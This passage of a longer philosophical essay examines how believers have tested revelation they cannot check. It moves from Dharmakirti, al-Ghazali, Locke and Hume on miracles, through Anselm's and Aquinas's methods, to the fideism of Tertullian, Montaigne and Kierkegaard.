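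Even on inaccessible matters, a scripture had to pass a threefold test: its teachings could not conflict with perception, ordinary inference, or its other teachings about inaccessible things. Tillemans reads the argument behind this test as an induction, in which people find a scripture trustworthy where they can check it and conclude that it is also trustworthy where they cannot. Dharmakirti also offered a second version of the argument, based on the four noble truths, which concern suffering, its cause, its end and the way to end it. He believed reason could confirm these truths, and that since the Buddha was right about these most important matters, people could rely on him about the rest.

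The second version of the test is stronger, because a teacher who understands why people suffer and how they can stop seems more likely to be right about karma than one who has only made no mistakes about ordinary objects such as vases. But non-Buddhists disputed the four noble truths, or at least the Buddhist account of them, so many of the people who most needed this test would have disagreed about whether the Buddha had passed it.

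Dharmakirti knew how this kind of induction can go wrong. In Gillon and Hayes (2008), *Dharmakīrti on the role of causation in inference*, a translation of part of his main work, he considers a cook who sees that most of the rice in a pot is done and concludes that all of it is, though some grains may still be hard. Similarly, a person who has eaten several sweet fruits from a branch cannot be certain that the next will be sweet. Dharmakirti thought such inferences were secure only if there was a natural connection, for example if the remaining grains had the same nature as the cooked ones and had been cooked in the same way.

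His pot of rice illustrates the problem Croesus faced. To infer that the uncheckable teachings are true, people need some reason to think that they came about in the same way as the checkable ones. *Indian Philosophy* describes Dharmakirti as sceptical that a teacher's good character could provide that reason, because he thought that people can control their behaviour and that a villain may act like a saint. He preferred to judge a source by whether its statements fit together. Coherence is easier to observe than virtue, but a careful liar can also tell a coherent story.

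Dharmakirti held that scripture "has no claim to certainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) reports that he thought people must rely on it for inaccessible matters only because they have no other way to find out. His commentator Shakyabuddhi added that people need scripture if they want to set out on the spiritual path.

This position is unusually candid, and it fits the calculation better than the Nyaya argument does. But if scripture is only the best guide available to someone who has already decided to follow a religious path, it gives other people little reason to start, and Dharmakirti seems to have realised that appeals to inaccessible facts would not persuade non-Buddhists.

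Buddhists applied the same reasoning to their opponents. Aryadeva, an earlier philosopher, had argued that the Buddha's correct teaching about emptiness, the absence of any fixed nature in things, should give people confidence in what he taught about matters they cannot investigate. He added that non-Buddhist teachers were wrong about things people can investigate, and so must be wrong about harder ones. The second argument is the stronger one if a teacher claims to know everything, because one mistake refutes the claim. It is weak against a teacher who claims less, since someone who is wrong about the structure of matter may still be right about how to live.

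### Al-Ghazali's physician

In *Deliverance from Error*, an account of his intellectual life written in his last years, al-Ghazali asked how someone can know that a particular man is a prophet. He thought people recognise prophets much as they recognise physicians. Someone who learns a little medicine and reads the works of Galen, the ancient Greek doctor, will come to see that Galen was a physician. Likewise, someone who understands what prophecy is and studies the Qur'an and the reports about Muhammad will come to see that he was a prophet.

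Al-Ghazali also wanted people to test a prophet's teachings by practicing them. Muhammad had taught that certain acts of worship purify the heart, and that God gives further knowledge to those who act on what they know. Believers can try this for themselves, and al-Ghazali wrote that after thousands of such experiences they will have knowledge that leaves no room for doubt. He thought this was much better than relying on miracles, such as a staff turning into a snake or the moon splitting in two. A miracle on its own might be magic, and a clever argument against miracles could then destroy a faith that rested on one.

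Al-Ghazali extended the comparison to instructions nobody understands. Muslims make two cycles of movements at the dawn prayer and four at the afternoon prayer, and reason cannot discover why. Similarly, a patient does not know why a prescription calls for twice as much of one ingredient as of another. Al-Ghazali imagined a sick man whose father, a loving and skilful physician, gives him a bitter medicine. The son would be foolish to refuse it until he understood how it worked. He has never seen his father's love or skill directly, but he has inferred them from years of his father's behaviour.

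This improves on Croesus's test because it uses many observations over a long time, and because the things the believer can check, such as whether prayer makes him less greedy, are close to the purpose of the whole teaching. But the calculation still applies. A religion might treat greed very well and be mistaken about what happens after death, and its followers would have the same experiences in this life whether or not it was mistaken. The sick man's father has presumably cured other patients of the same disease, but no one has come back to report on what happens after death, which is the part of the prophet's treatment that matters most.

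A test by practice can also change the person who carries it out. Hayes finds this problem in Dharmakirti, who recommended repeated meditation on Buddhist truths. Dharmakirti also observed that people mad with desire or fear vividly see things that are not there. Long practice can likewise make a false belief feel like something one has seen. Dharmakirti therefore trusted a meditator's experience only if reason supported what it showed. Hayes complains that Dharmakirti ultimately counted experiences as reliable when they agreed with Buddhist doctrine, which Hayes calls a "disappointing return to dogmatism". Al-Ghazali's believer faces a milder form of this problem, because after thousands of prayers, the teaching he set out to test may have done much to shape his idea of a pure heart.

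### Locke's rule

Locke agreed that whatever God has revealed is certainly true, but he insisted that reason must judge whether God has revealed it. Many theologians could accept this rule because it lets people believe things they cannot check, as long as they have checked the source. Some believers, known as fideists, rejected even this role for reason.

In a chapter on "enthusiasm", by which he meant false claims to divine inspiration, Locke complained that people who claimed an inner light reasoned in a circle. They were sure that an idea was a revelation because they believed it so firmly, and they believed it firmly because it was a revelation. Strong feelings cannot break the circle, because people have equally strong feelings about opposite doctrines. Locke pointed out that the prophets of the Bible had wanted outward signs as well. Moses saw a bush that burned without burning up,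 and God turned his staff into a snake. Gideon asked for two signs before he would lead an army.

Locke allowed that God could enlighten someone directly, but asked how that person could tell that it came from God. He thought they should look for agreement with reason or scripture, or for an outward sign. But judging the signs may take as much learning as judging the doctrine. A villager in Locke's England could not examine Greek manuscripts or question a witness who had died sixteen centuries earlier, so he would have to trust scholars, who disagreed with one another.

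### Miracles as credentials

Christian theologians developed the search for outward signs into an account of the motives of credibility, the evidence that a message comes from God. The most important of these were miracles, which Aquinas had used to show that assent to the mysteries is not foolish. A miracle can serve as evidence for people who did not see it only if they can believe it on someone else's word.

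The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people who cannot check a revelation's content can hardly ever test it. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. People accept laws of nature because experience has supported them without exception, so their evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. The evidence for a miracle is the testimony of witnesses, and experience shows that witnesses often lie or make mistakes. Hume concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

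He then argued that no actual testimony had come close. People enjoy tales of wonder, and religious people may lie for a cause they think holy. He also thought miracle stories were most common among uneducated nations. Finally, he argued that the miracles of different religions count against one another. If a miracle shows that one religion's doctrines are true, it is evidence against every religion that contradicts those doctrines, and therefore against the miracles of those religions.

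Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, replied in 1767 that people often accept improbable things on very ordinary testimony. The odds against any particular ticket winning a lottery are enormous, but readers believe a newspaper that prints the winning number. Price was right that a low probability beforehand does not settle the matter, but the lottery report is believable partly because a careless printer could have printed any of thousands of wrong numbers and was very unlikely to print this one by mistake. Delphi's answer about the tortoise was impressive for the same reason. People who invent or exaggerate religious wonders tend to tell stories of healing and life after death, because their listeners hope for these things, rather than choosing at random.

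The American philosopher of science John Earman revived the case against Hume in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). He argued that a long run of uniform experience should never make people certain that an exception is impossible. Physicists have observed huge numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and still look for one that does. If a miracle has any probability above zero, enough independent testimony can make it likely.

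Suppose the chance that a certain dead man came back to life is one in a trillion, and each witness is 99 times as likely to report it if it happened as if it did not. One witness raises the chance to about one in ten billion. Seven independent witnesses raise it to about 99%.

Earman's argument depends on the witnesses being independent. If six of them are repeating what the first one told them, the chance remains about one in ten billion. Witnesses to religious miracles have usually known one another, shared the same hopes and talked the matter over before anyone wrote it down. The argument succeeds against the claim that testimony could never establish a miracle, but it leaves Hume's remarks about how people actually come to tell such stories mostly intact. Earman was not trying to defend any particular miracle.

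Even if people were certain that a miracle had happened, they would still have to ask what it proves. Locke took up this question in *A Discourse of Miracles*, published after his death. In Exodus, Moses's brother Aaron throws down his staff before Pharaoh and it becomes a snake. Pharaoh's magicians do the same with their staffs, but Aaron's swallows theirs. Locke reasoned that God would not let a weaker power outdo his own messenger, so people should believe whoever shows the greater power. But a being that could raise the dead might still lie about heaven, and spectators can compare only the powers they happen to see.

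Theologians usually answered that a good God would not let a deceiver work a real miracle, because blameless people would then be misled. A miracle people can see would then be evidence for a doctrine they cannot check. But this argument relies on a belief about God's character, which a person would need to hold on other grounds. It also seems to conflict with Deuteronomy 13, where God allows a false prophet's sign to come true.

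Leibniz compared the motives of credibility, the reasons for accepting a revelation as genuine, to the commission that a new governor shows to an assembly before presiding over it. The assembly checks the seal once, not each time he gives an order. But a commission lists the governor's powers in writing. If a man healed the sick and then taught about the Trinity, his listeners would still have to work out how much of his teaching the healing gave them reason to believe.

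## What work does "faith seeking understanding" leave to the mind?

Augustine thought that someone who accepts a revelation as genuine should go on to understand it, rather than just learn it by heart. He often quoted Isaiah in support: "Unless ye believe, ye shall not understand."

The line depends on a translation, though the advice could be sound even if Isaiah never gave it. In the Hebrew text of Isaiah 7:9, the prophet warns King Ahaz of Judah, who fears an invasion, that he will not stand firm unless he has faith. The Greek translators turned this into a remark about understanding, and Augustine's Latin Bible followed them. Augustine knew of the other reading, and Aquinas noted that the quotation came from only "one translation".

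Augustine argued that people who insist on seeing before they believe have the order wrong. In *Sermon LXXVI*, he said they want to climb but forget the steps. *Sermon LXXXIX* describes understanding as the reward of faith, and *Sermon 43* compares believing to sowing a crop. But Augustine also thought some understanding must come before belief. Later in *Sermon 43*, he grants that an imagined opponent who wants to understand so that he may believe has a point, because people must understand the preacher's words before they can believe them. They must still believe God's word before they can understand it.

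In ordinary learning, too, trust often comes before understanding. An apprentice carpenter does as she is told for months before she sees why. But people with no training can still tell whether her chairs wobble. If only believers can understand a doctrine, outsiders have no such way to check that the believers' understanding is real.

### Anselm's programme

Anselm, a monk at Bec in Normandy who later became archbishop of Canterbury, gave Augustine's idea its best-known name. Miller and Roth (2022), in *Monologion and Proslogion by Saint Anselm*, date the *Monologion* to 1076 and the *Proslogion* to 1077-78. In *Proslogium* (an older spelling of *Proslogion*), Anselm explains that he first called the book *Faith Seeking Understanding*. He also adapted a line from Isaiah into "I believe in order to understand."

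The main argument of Anselm's Proslogion shows the kind of understanding he hoped for. Anselm describes God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even a fool who denies that God exists understands these words, so such a being exists at least in his mind. But if it existed only there, people could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality, which is a contradiction. Anselm then thanks God that he now understands what he first believed, and says he could not fail to understand it even if he were unwilling to believe it. A monk named Gaunilo soon objected that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Most philosophers since have thought that the argument fails somewhere, which suggests that a person can feel unable to doubt a conclusion without having proved it.

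Adams (1992), in *Fides Quaerens Intellectum*, stresses that Anselm wrote mostly for fellow monks, who wanted above all to see God. Anselm thought the understanding people can gain in this life lies between faith and that sight. Adams finds that Anselm treated authority as a tutor who helps students ask sensible questions. But Anselm also held that no Christian should debate whether something the Church believes is false. He thought Christians should look for the reason it is true and bow their heads if they cannot find one.

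Adams compares this rule to one for schoolchildren learning geometry. A pupil whose proofs contradict the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees will get nowhere, though a genius might found a new branch of geometry that way, as several mathematicians did in the nineteenth century. A rule that protects beginners from mistakes can therefore also keep experts from making a discovery, and Anselm applied his rule to experts too. Adams no longer regards the Bible as infallible. She would treat scripture and the creeds as tutors with whom a theologian may disagree, but not lightly or in haste.

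### Finding likenesses

A believer can look for something familiar that resembles a mystery. In *On the Trinity*, Augustine looked for a likeness of the Trinity in the human mind, because Genesis says that God made people in his image, and he chose memory, understanding and will. These differ, since remembering a tune is not the same as wanting to hear it. Yet they belong to one mind, and each includes the others. A woman can remember that she understands and wills, understand that she remembers and wills, and will to remember and understand.

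Augustine held that the Father, the Son and the Spirit do everything together, and he used the comparison to explain how only the Son could then be born as a human being. He argued that the word "memory" refers only to memory, but a speaker needs memory, understanding and will to say it. In the same way, three persons could work together to bring about a birth that belonged to only one of them.

In the last book of the work, he explained where the likeness fails. A person has memory, understanding and will but is not any of them, whereas God is the Trinity. A person also needs memory to remember, but the Father does not need the Son in order to understand.

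Augustine may also have found three powers because he was looking for three. Plato had divided the soul differently, into reason, spirit and appetite. Aquinas, who used Augustine's comparison, thought that the mind's memory belongs to its intellect, leaving only two powers, intellect and will. A theologian whose church taught that God is two persons could have compared God to those two. The comparison can help someone who already accepts the Trinity to answer a question about it, but the match between the mind and the doctrine is hardly evidence that the doctrine is true.

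### Why God had to become human

Anselm attempted something more ambitious in his dialogue *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"). Trotter (2022), in *Cur Deus Homo by Saint Anselm*, dates it to 1098. Anselm's partner, the monk Boso, speaks for unbelievers, who ask why God should have become human and died to save people when he could have saved them with a simple command.

Many earlier Christians had answered that people put themselves in the devil's power by sinning, and that God had to free them without cheating the devil of his rights. Anselm rejects this in *Cur Deus Homo*. The devil and human beings both belong to God, so the devil has no more rights over people than a slave has over another slave he has persuaded to run away. Another traditional answer relied on patterns. Death came through a man's disobedience, so life should come through a man's obedience, and the devil won by means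 of a tree, so he should lose by means of one. Boso says that such patterns are beautiful, but that unbelievers will think Christians are "painting upon a cloud", so he wants a reason why God had to become human.

Anselm agrees to argue as if nobody had ever heard of Christ. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. God made human beings for a happiness they cannot have while they remain in sin, and everyone sins.
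2. Every rational creature owes God complete obedience. To sin is to withhold it, and so to rob God of honour.
3. A sinner must give back what he took and add something for the insult, just as a man who endangers someone's life owes more than her safety. Anselm calls this satisfaction.
4. God cannot simply overlook the debt, because he would then be treating the guilty like the innocent and leaving disorder in his kingdom. Either the sinner makes satisfaction or God punishes him.
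5. Punishment would deprive people of the happiness God made them for, and God does not abandon what he has begun. So someone must make satisfaction.
6. Sinners cannot do it. They already owe God their obedience, repentance and good works, so they have nothing extra to offer. The debt is also enormous. It would be wrong to cast a single glance against God's will even to save the universe, so satisfaction for that glance must be worth more than the universe.
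7. Only God can give something worth more than everything that is not God. But only a human being ought to give it, because human beings owe it.
8. So the giver must be one person who is both fully God and fully human.
9. This person owes God obedience, as everyone does, but he does not owe God his death, because he has never sinned. His life is a greater good than all sins are evils, so by giving it up freely he more than pays the debt.
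10. Such a gift deserves a reward. He needs nothing himself, so he passes the reward to human beings, and God cancels their debt.

Christians already believed that Christ was divine, human and sinless and that he died willingly. Anselm's argument gives each of these beliefs a role, and if it works, it explains a great deal.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. Boso asks why God, who tells people to forgive those who wrong them, should not do the same. Anselm replies that punishment belongs to God alone, and that God's freedom extends only to what is fitting for him. He imagines a rich man who lets someone knock a precious pearl into the mud, then returns it to its casket unwashed. But a muddy pearl needs washing, and a sinner who had thoroughly reformed would seem clean whether or not anyone had made amends for the sin.

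Boso also recalls the promise in scripture that God will forget the sins of anyone who turns away from them. Anselm answers that the promise applies only to people who awaited Christ or who believe in him. This is an odd reply, since he has agreed to leave Christ out. It would not have persuaded Jewish readers, who knew the promise from Ezekiel and had no reason to add the condition. *Necessity and Unfittingness in Anselm's Cur Deus Homo* (1987) reports that such readers matter because some scholars think Boso speaks for Jews and Muslims in particular. The article adds that Anselm assumed premises he thought his audience shared rather than deriving them from reason alone.

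According to the same article, Anselm usually argues that God had to do something because the alternatives would be unworthy of him, and seldom just because it would be fitting. Ruling out the alternatives requires a complete list of them, which Anselm does not always have. In the ninth step, he shows that obedience would not be enough of a gift and that a voluntary death would be, but he does not rule out every other gift.

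Boso also worries that people owe God no thanks if God had to save them. Anselm answers that a man who freely promises a present today must give it tomorrow, and still deserves thanks. *Anselm on the Necessity of the Incarnation* (2008) similarly argues that, for Anselm, God had to become human only because of his own nature and earlier choices. McIntosh, in *God, Creator of His Own Necessity*, thinks this kind of reading still wrongly assumes that God faced possibilities he had not made.

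### Being sure without seeing how

Anselm did not expect to explain everything he thought he could prove. In the *Monologion*, he argues by reason that God is in some way three, then admits in chapter 64 that he cannot say how. He thinks someone investigating an incomprehensible thing should be satisfied to learn that it certainly exists. If the proofs are good, the lack of an explanation should not make them less certain.

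This is sensible advice for someone who has good proofs, as Anselm thought he did. A believer who agrees with Aquinas that nobody can prove the Trinity cannot use the advice in the same way.

Adams finds that Anselm adjusted his confidence to the subject. He was surest that God exists. He was confident that God is three in one, but not about how this is so or what there are three of. He was most cautious about what a perfectly good being would do, since people see little of God's goodness. For example, justice seems to require God to return evil for evil, but according to scripture he shows mercy. Anselm came to think that sparing the wicked can suit God's own nature.

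Adams reports that Anselm also held that before any angel had sinned, the angels could not be sure God would punish sin, because he might forgive it instead. Yet the fourth step of Anselm's argument in *Cur Deus Homo* is that God could not simply forgive sin. Adams notes that Anselm thought this principle reasonable in itself. But if sinless angels could not rely on it, Anselm may have found it obvious partly because he already knew that God had not simply forgiven sin.

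### Abelard and Bernard

The logician Peter Abelard wanted to take inquiry further. In his autobiography he recalls that his students asked for reasons they could follow. They said it was useless to utter words that nobody grasped, and that people cannot believe what they have not first understood. Abelard wrote a treatise on the Trinity for them, and in 1121 a council at Soissons made him burn it.

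Abelard kept writing about the Trinity, and in one comparison he used a bronze seal. The seal comes from the bronze and is the same stuff, but the bronze does not come from the seal. The Son likewise comes from the Father and has the same substance. Abelard also associated the Father with power, the Son with wisdom (which he called a kind of power), and the Spirit with goodness.

Bernard of Clairvaux, an abbot and the most influential preacher of the time, attacked these ideas in a long letter to Pope Innocent II. He concluded that Abelard had given the Father full power, the Son some power and the Spirit none. He also objected to Abelard's definition of faith as *existimatio*, an estimate or judgement about things people do not see. Bernard took this to mean that faith was mere opinion, and insisted that faith was certain. He asked what could be more contrary to reason than using reason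 to go beyond reason. In 1140 or 1141, Abelard refused to answer the charges before an assembly of bishops at Sens and appealed to the pope, who condemned him.

Abelard and Bernard were not as far apart as this suggests. Abelard had said that he offered only something likely and close to human reason, and did not claim to teach the truth about God as it is. Bernard later wrote that there is nothing people would rather know than what they already know by faith, though he expected them to gain that knowledge mainly in the next life.

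Bernard was right that a comparison can lead listeners to a conclusion the speaker did not intend. A seal contains only some of the world's bronze, so someone could easily infer from Abelard's comparison that the Son has only some of God's power. But Augustine's comparison has the same weakness, and he dealt with it by saying where the likeness stops. Abelard's students also had a fair complaint, since a teacher who offers no comparison leaves them to invent their own. The condemnation settled what Abelard could teach but did not show how a better comparison would have differed from his.

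### Fitting but not proved

Aquinas gave the mind a more modest task than Anselm had. He thought God could have saved people in many other ways, and could have forgiven sins without any satisfaction and without injustice, just as a person may forgive a wrong done to himself. In the *Summa Theologiae* he distinguishes two ways something can be necessary for a purpose. Food is necessary for staying alive because people die without it, while a horse is necessary for a journey only in that it makes the journey better and more convenient. Aquinas thought it was necessary in the second sense for God to become human, as the most suitable way to save people. Theologians call such arguments arguments from fittingness.

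Aquinas's comparison of such arguments to astronomical epicycles is more exact than it may look. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every twenty-six months it moves backward for several weeks. Ancient astronomers explained this by supposing that Mars moves round a small circle whose centre moves round the earth on a larger one. Copernicus later explained the same motion by supposing that the earth overtakes Mars as both go round the sun.

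If all the orbits were perfect circles, the sun-centered scheme and the ancient earth-centered one could predict exactly the same position for Mars on every night. In the sun-centered scheme, the path from the earth to Mars has two steps, from the earth to the sun and then from the sun to Mars. Over time, the first step traces a small circle and the second a large one. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the ancient scheme, and the total is the same. So a perfect record of where Mars appears would not show which scheme was true. Astronomers needed other evidence, such as tiny yearly shifts in the apparent positions of the stars.

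*Whether the trinity of the divine persons can be known by natural reason* gives a theological example of the same kind of reasoning. Aquinas says that knowing about the Trinity helps people think correctly about creation. If God made everything through his Word, he did not create because he had to. If love proceeds within God, he created out of love for his own goodness and not because he needed anything. The doctrine therefore fits well with the belief that God created freely. But Jews and Muslims, who do not believe in the Trinity, also believe that God created freely and needed nothing.

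Aquinas thought that presenting such arguments as proofs would invite ridicule and lower the dignity of faith, which concerns things beyond human reason. He advised Christians to argue from authority with people who accept it, and to show everyone else only that the faith is not impossible. According to *The Trinity Naturally Unknowable*, his followers have generally held that reason cannot positively prove even that the Trinity is possible, so in practice showing that the faith is not impossible means answering objections.

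A passage in *Cur Deus Homo* may illustrate the danger. Anselm argues that God planned a perfect number of rational beings for heaven, that some angels fell, and that humans must make up the number. He then considers at length whether more people will be saved than angels fell. He says his conclusion is only his opinion for the present, but a reader who met this passage first might well take the rest of the book less seriously.

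### Barth's reading of Anselm

The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth rejected attempts to reach God by reason alone, and in a 1931 book on the *Proslogion* he argued that philosophers had misread Anselm as making one. Barth read "that than which nothing greater can be conceived" as a name for God that Anselm received in faith and that forbids people to imagine anything above God. On this reading, a theologian takes the whole creed as true, treats one article as the unknown *x*, and works it out from the others. The theologian never doubted that the article is true and aims to understand how it is true.

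Much of the *Proslogion* supports Barth's reading. It is a prayer, and Anselm introduces his description of God with the words "we believe". Walz, in *The “Logic” of Faith Seeking Understanding*, similarly warns against skipping the preface and the opening prayer to get to the famous argument. But Barth's reading is harder to reconcile with Anselm's remark that he could not now fail to understand that God exists, even if he did not want to believe it. Adams also points out that Anselm meant the *Monologion* partly for unbelievers, and later treated the *Proslogion*'s arguments as open to them too.

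Anselm probably saw no conflict between praying for insight and expecting the resulting argument to convince an unbeliever. Adams argues that Anselm thought God helps every inquirer, including those who do not realise it. Barth's algebra fits *Cur Deus Homo* quite well, since Anselm sets aside the creed's claims about Christ and tries to derive them from the rest. But Anselm hoped that non-Christians would accept the remaining premises too.

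### Understanding or only coherence?

Coherent beliefs fit together and support one another, as do the events of a well-plotted novel. Understanding also requires being right about what depends on what. A Muslim scholar could study *Cur Deus Homo* until she explained as well as Boso why, for Anselm, only someone both divine and human could pay the debt of sin. She would then understand Anselm's teaching, but she would not think she had learned why God became human, because she does not believe that he did. The same study gives Boso an understanding of God only if the teaching is true, and he accepted it as true before he began.

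It is also hard to tell from Anselm's work how much he understood. He said that anything he wrote that contradicted scripture would be false, so on most important points he already had the answer. Like a pupil with the answers at the back of the book, he could adjust his working until it came out right. A teacher who suspects a pupil of this will set him a problem that is not in the book.

But his reasoning sometimes led him to new conclusions. He rejected the view that the devil had rights over humanity, although respected writers had defended it. He also argued that fallen angels can never be saved, because their saviour would have to be both God and an angel, and angels are not one family as human beings are.

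A harder case is whether everyone will be saved. Anselm did not think so. De La Noval (2018) argues in *Anselmian apocatastasis* that the book's own logic requires universal salvation and that its argument fails without it. The difficulty arises in the fifth step. If it would be unworthy of God to abandon his purpose for human beings in general, it seems unworthy of him to abandon it for most of them. Anselm could reply that God's purpose is only to fill the places in heaven, or that Christ's payment makes salvation possible but people must still accept it.

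Such a case gives some indication of whether the reasons affect what a believer accepts. Believers would be treating the fifth step as a real reason if they came to expect universal salvation because of it, or gave it up because of what it implied, but not if they kept it where it supported the creed and ignored it elsewhere.

Anselm and Aquinas accepted the same creed, including that God had become human, but Anselm thought that God could not have forgiven sins without satisfaction and Aquinas thought that he could. At least one of them had a coherent account that was wrong about why God did what he did. How convincing an account feels doesn't help much in deciding which, since Boso repeatedly tells Anselm that nothing could be more reasonable.

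## Why did some believers reject the demand for reasons?

Anselm and Aquinas disagreed about how much reason could prove, but both thought it was good for believers to look for reasons. Other Christians have thought that anyone who asks for reasons misunderstands what faith is. Fideism, from the Latin *fides* ("faith"), is the view that religious faith does not need, or should not seek, support from reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, French theologians were using the word by 1854, and it soon became mostly a term of abuse, so few of the thinkers historians call fideists used the name themselves.

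Moderate fideists hold that people may believe a religious claim that goes beyond the evidence, while strong fideists hold that they may believe one that goes against it. Suppose a sailor's ship is long overdue and nobody knows what happened to it. If his sister firmly believes that he is alive, her belief goes beyond the evidence. If she still believes this after the rest of the crew have come home and described his funeral, her belief goes against it.

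### "I believe because it is absurd"

The usual motto for strong fideism is *credo quia absurdum*, "I believe because it is absurd". Tertullian, who wrote in Carthage around the year 200, never said it, though people generally attribute it to him.

The real passage comes from a quarrel between two believers in Christ. Marcion taught that Christ only seemed to have a human body, because birth and death would be unworthy of God. Tertullian replied in *On the Flesh of Christ* that God had chosen the foolish things of the world to confound the wise, as Paul wrote, and that without a real body there was no real death and no hope for anyone else. He wrote that he was not ashamed of the crucifixion precisely because it was shameful. In Ernest Evans's translation, published in the Tertullian Project's *De carne Christi*, he then calls the death of the Son of God "immediately credible" because it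 is "silly" (*ineptum*), and his resurrection "certain" because it is "impossible".

These lines still sound like a rejection of reason, but Tertullian also wrote that nothing should be believed rashly, and that God wanted people to treat and understand everything by reason. He may have meant only that worldly people think such things impossible for a god. Or he may have been borrowing an argument from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* that some stories are too unlikely for anyone to have made up. *Absurdities impossible to invent* defends this second reading and finds similar arguments in Augustine and the early Christian writer Minucius Felix.

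If Tertullian meant that, he was offering evidence. It is fairly good evidence for the crucifixion, since people inventing a god would be unlikely to have him executed as a criminal, but much weaker evidence for the resurrection, which is the kind of miracle people hope for.

*I Believe Because it is Absurd* (Harrison, 2017) traces the origin of the motto in its title. In seventeenth-century England, the common version became "I believe because it is impossible". Voltaire, the French critic of the Church, added the absurdity in a satirical dialogue of 1767, in which a character claims that Augustine believed something because it was absurd and because it was impossible. Later writers kept the absurdity but attributed the line to Tertullian again. Harrison thinks the motto has persisted despite the historical evidence because it is so useful to people who want to portray faith as irrational.

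### Montaigne and the weakness of reason

A more influential route to fideism began with doubts about reason in general. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne had translated a book by Raymond Sebond, a Spanish doctor who tried to prove every article of the Christian faith by natural reason. A visiting scholar had given the book to Montaigne's father as a remedy for Luther's new ideas. In *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, Montaigne set out to defend the book against two complaints.

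Some of Sebond's readers said that Christians should not rest their belief on human reason. Montaigne agreed that only God's grace can give people faith, but he thought they should still use all the reason they have in its service. To other readers, who said that Sebond's arguments were weak, he replied, in effect, that everyone's arguments are weak. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism* explains, he drew on the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who suspended judgement. He argued that animals seem to perceive the world differently from people, that nobody can show the human version is the right one, and that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing. He also raised the same regress as Kumarila, since any way of judging between appearances would need another to justify it.

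Montaigne thought this humiliation was useful because it leaves a person "naked and empty" and ready to receive faith from God. Catholic writers used such arguments against the Protestants. If reason cannot settle religious questions, they argued, it cannot give anyone a good reason to become a Protestant, so people should stay in the church they already belong to. Montaigne often advised people to keep to the customs of their country.

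An obvious weakness of the advice is that it would also have kept the grandchildren of the first Lutherans Lutheran, and the first Christians pagan or Jewish. And if people can't judge between religions, it is not clear how they can judge that keeping the one they have is safer.

Montaigne warned his intended reader, probably the princess Marguerite of Valois, that the attack on reason was a "final fencer's trick", a desperate move to be used only as a last resort. He also complained that people were Christians in the same way that they were "Perigordians or Germans", Périgord being his own part of France, and that other witnesses, with similar promises and threats, might have given them the opposite belief. He thought real faith would have a better source than birthplace.

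Scholars disagree about how much of the scepticism was Montaigne's own. Hartle describes two common readings in *The Dialectic of Faith and Reason in the Essays of Montaigne*. In one he was a secret atheist, and in the other a sincere fideist who used doubt to clear the way for faith. He may also have been arguing only from his opponents' assumptions, to show that they had no right to be so hard on Sebond.

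### Why the Catholic Church refused the help

Catholics had found scepticism useful against Protestants, but their Church came to regard fideism as an error. Louis Bautain, a priest who taught philosophy in Strasbourg, held that reason could not prove God's existence and that people had to begin from revelation. His bishop objected, and in 1840 Bautain signed six theses contradicting this view.

In them he accepted that reasoning can prove God's existence with certainty, and that faith cannot be used to prove it to an atheist, because faith comes after revelation. He accepted that Christ's miracles had not lost their force as evidence for later generations, and that Christians have no right to expect an unbeliever to accept the resurrection before offering proofs. He also accepted that original sin had weakened reason but left it strong enough to lead people to God and to the revelations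 given through Moses and Christ.

It is odd for a bishop to use his authority to settle that reason comes before authority. But the theses do give Catholics a way to respond to someone who asks why they should believe this revelation and not another. They also mean that a Catholic who accepts them and finds Hume's case against miracles convincing cannot then rely on faith alone.

The First Vatican Council took the same side in 1870. In his 1998 encyclical letter *Fides et Ratio* ("Faith and Reason"), Pope John Paul II warned of a "resurgence of fideism". In his view, fideists fail to see that people need rational knowledge and philosophy to understand their faith, and even to be able to believe in God.

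### Kierkegaard's case against objective reasons

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought that good evidence would not help faith and might harm it. He argued this in *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), which he published under the name of Johannes Climacus, an invented author who says he is not a Christian. Scholars therefore disagree about how far Climacus speaks for Kierkegaard. Kierkegaard was arguing partly against followers of the German philosopher Hegel, who treated Christianity as part of a philosophical system. Tallach argues in *In Order There to Find God* that readers who forget this quarrel will misunderstand Kierkegaard's criticism of the objective. For example, Climacus's remark that truth is subjectivity can sound as if he thought any belief is true for the person who holds it passionately. Adams (1993) argues in *Truth and Subjectivity* that he did not mean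 to deny that Christian beliefs are objectively true.

Robert Adams is an American philosopher whose wife, Marilyn Adams, wrote the study of Anselm's method. His earlier paper, *Kierkegaard's Arguments Against Objective Reasoning in Religion* (1977), sets out three arguments he found in the *Postscript*. He defined objective reasoning as reasoning that almost every intelligent, fair-minded and well-informed person would accept as showing that something is true or probable.

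Adams calls the first of them the approximation argument. Christians hold historical beliefs, such as that Jesus rose from the dead, and historical evidence never completely rules out error. For example, the chance that the American Civil War never happened might be one in a number with two million zeros. Nobody needs to worry about that for ordinary purposes, but a Christian's eternal happiness is at stake, and Climacus holds that when people have an infinite interest in something, no risk is too small to worry about. He concludes that faith requires a leap, because it means disregarding the risk and evidence cannot justify doing that.

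Adams replies that people can have good reason to disregard a risk even when it worries them. He imagines a woman who rightly thinks it 99.9% probable that her husband loves her, but who is anxious about the remaining chance. She wants to trust him completely if he loves her, at least as much as she wants not to be deceived if he doesn't. If she trusts him, she has one chance in a thousand of being deceived, whereas if she holds back, she has 999 chances in a thousand of spoiling a real love. The evidence therefore gives her a reason to disregard the risk. Someone who wanted above all to commit themselves to the truth about Jesus could reason the same way, provided the evidence really did favour one side.

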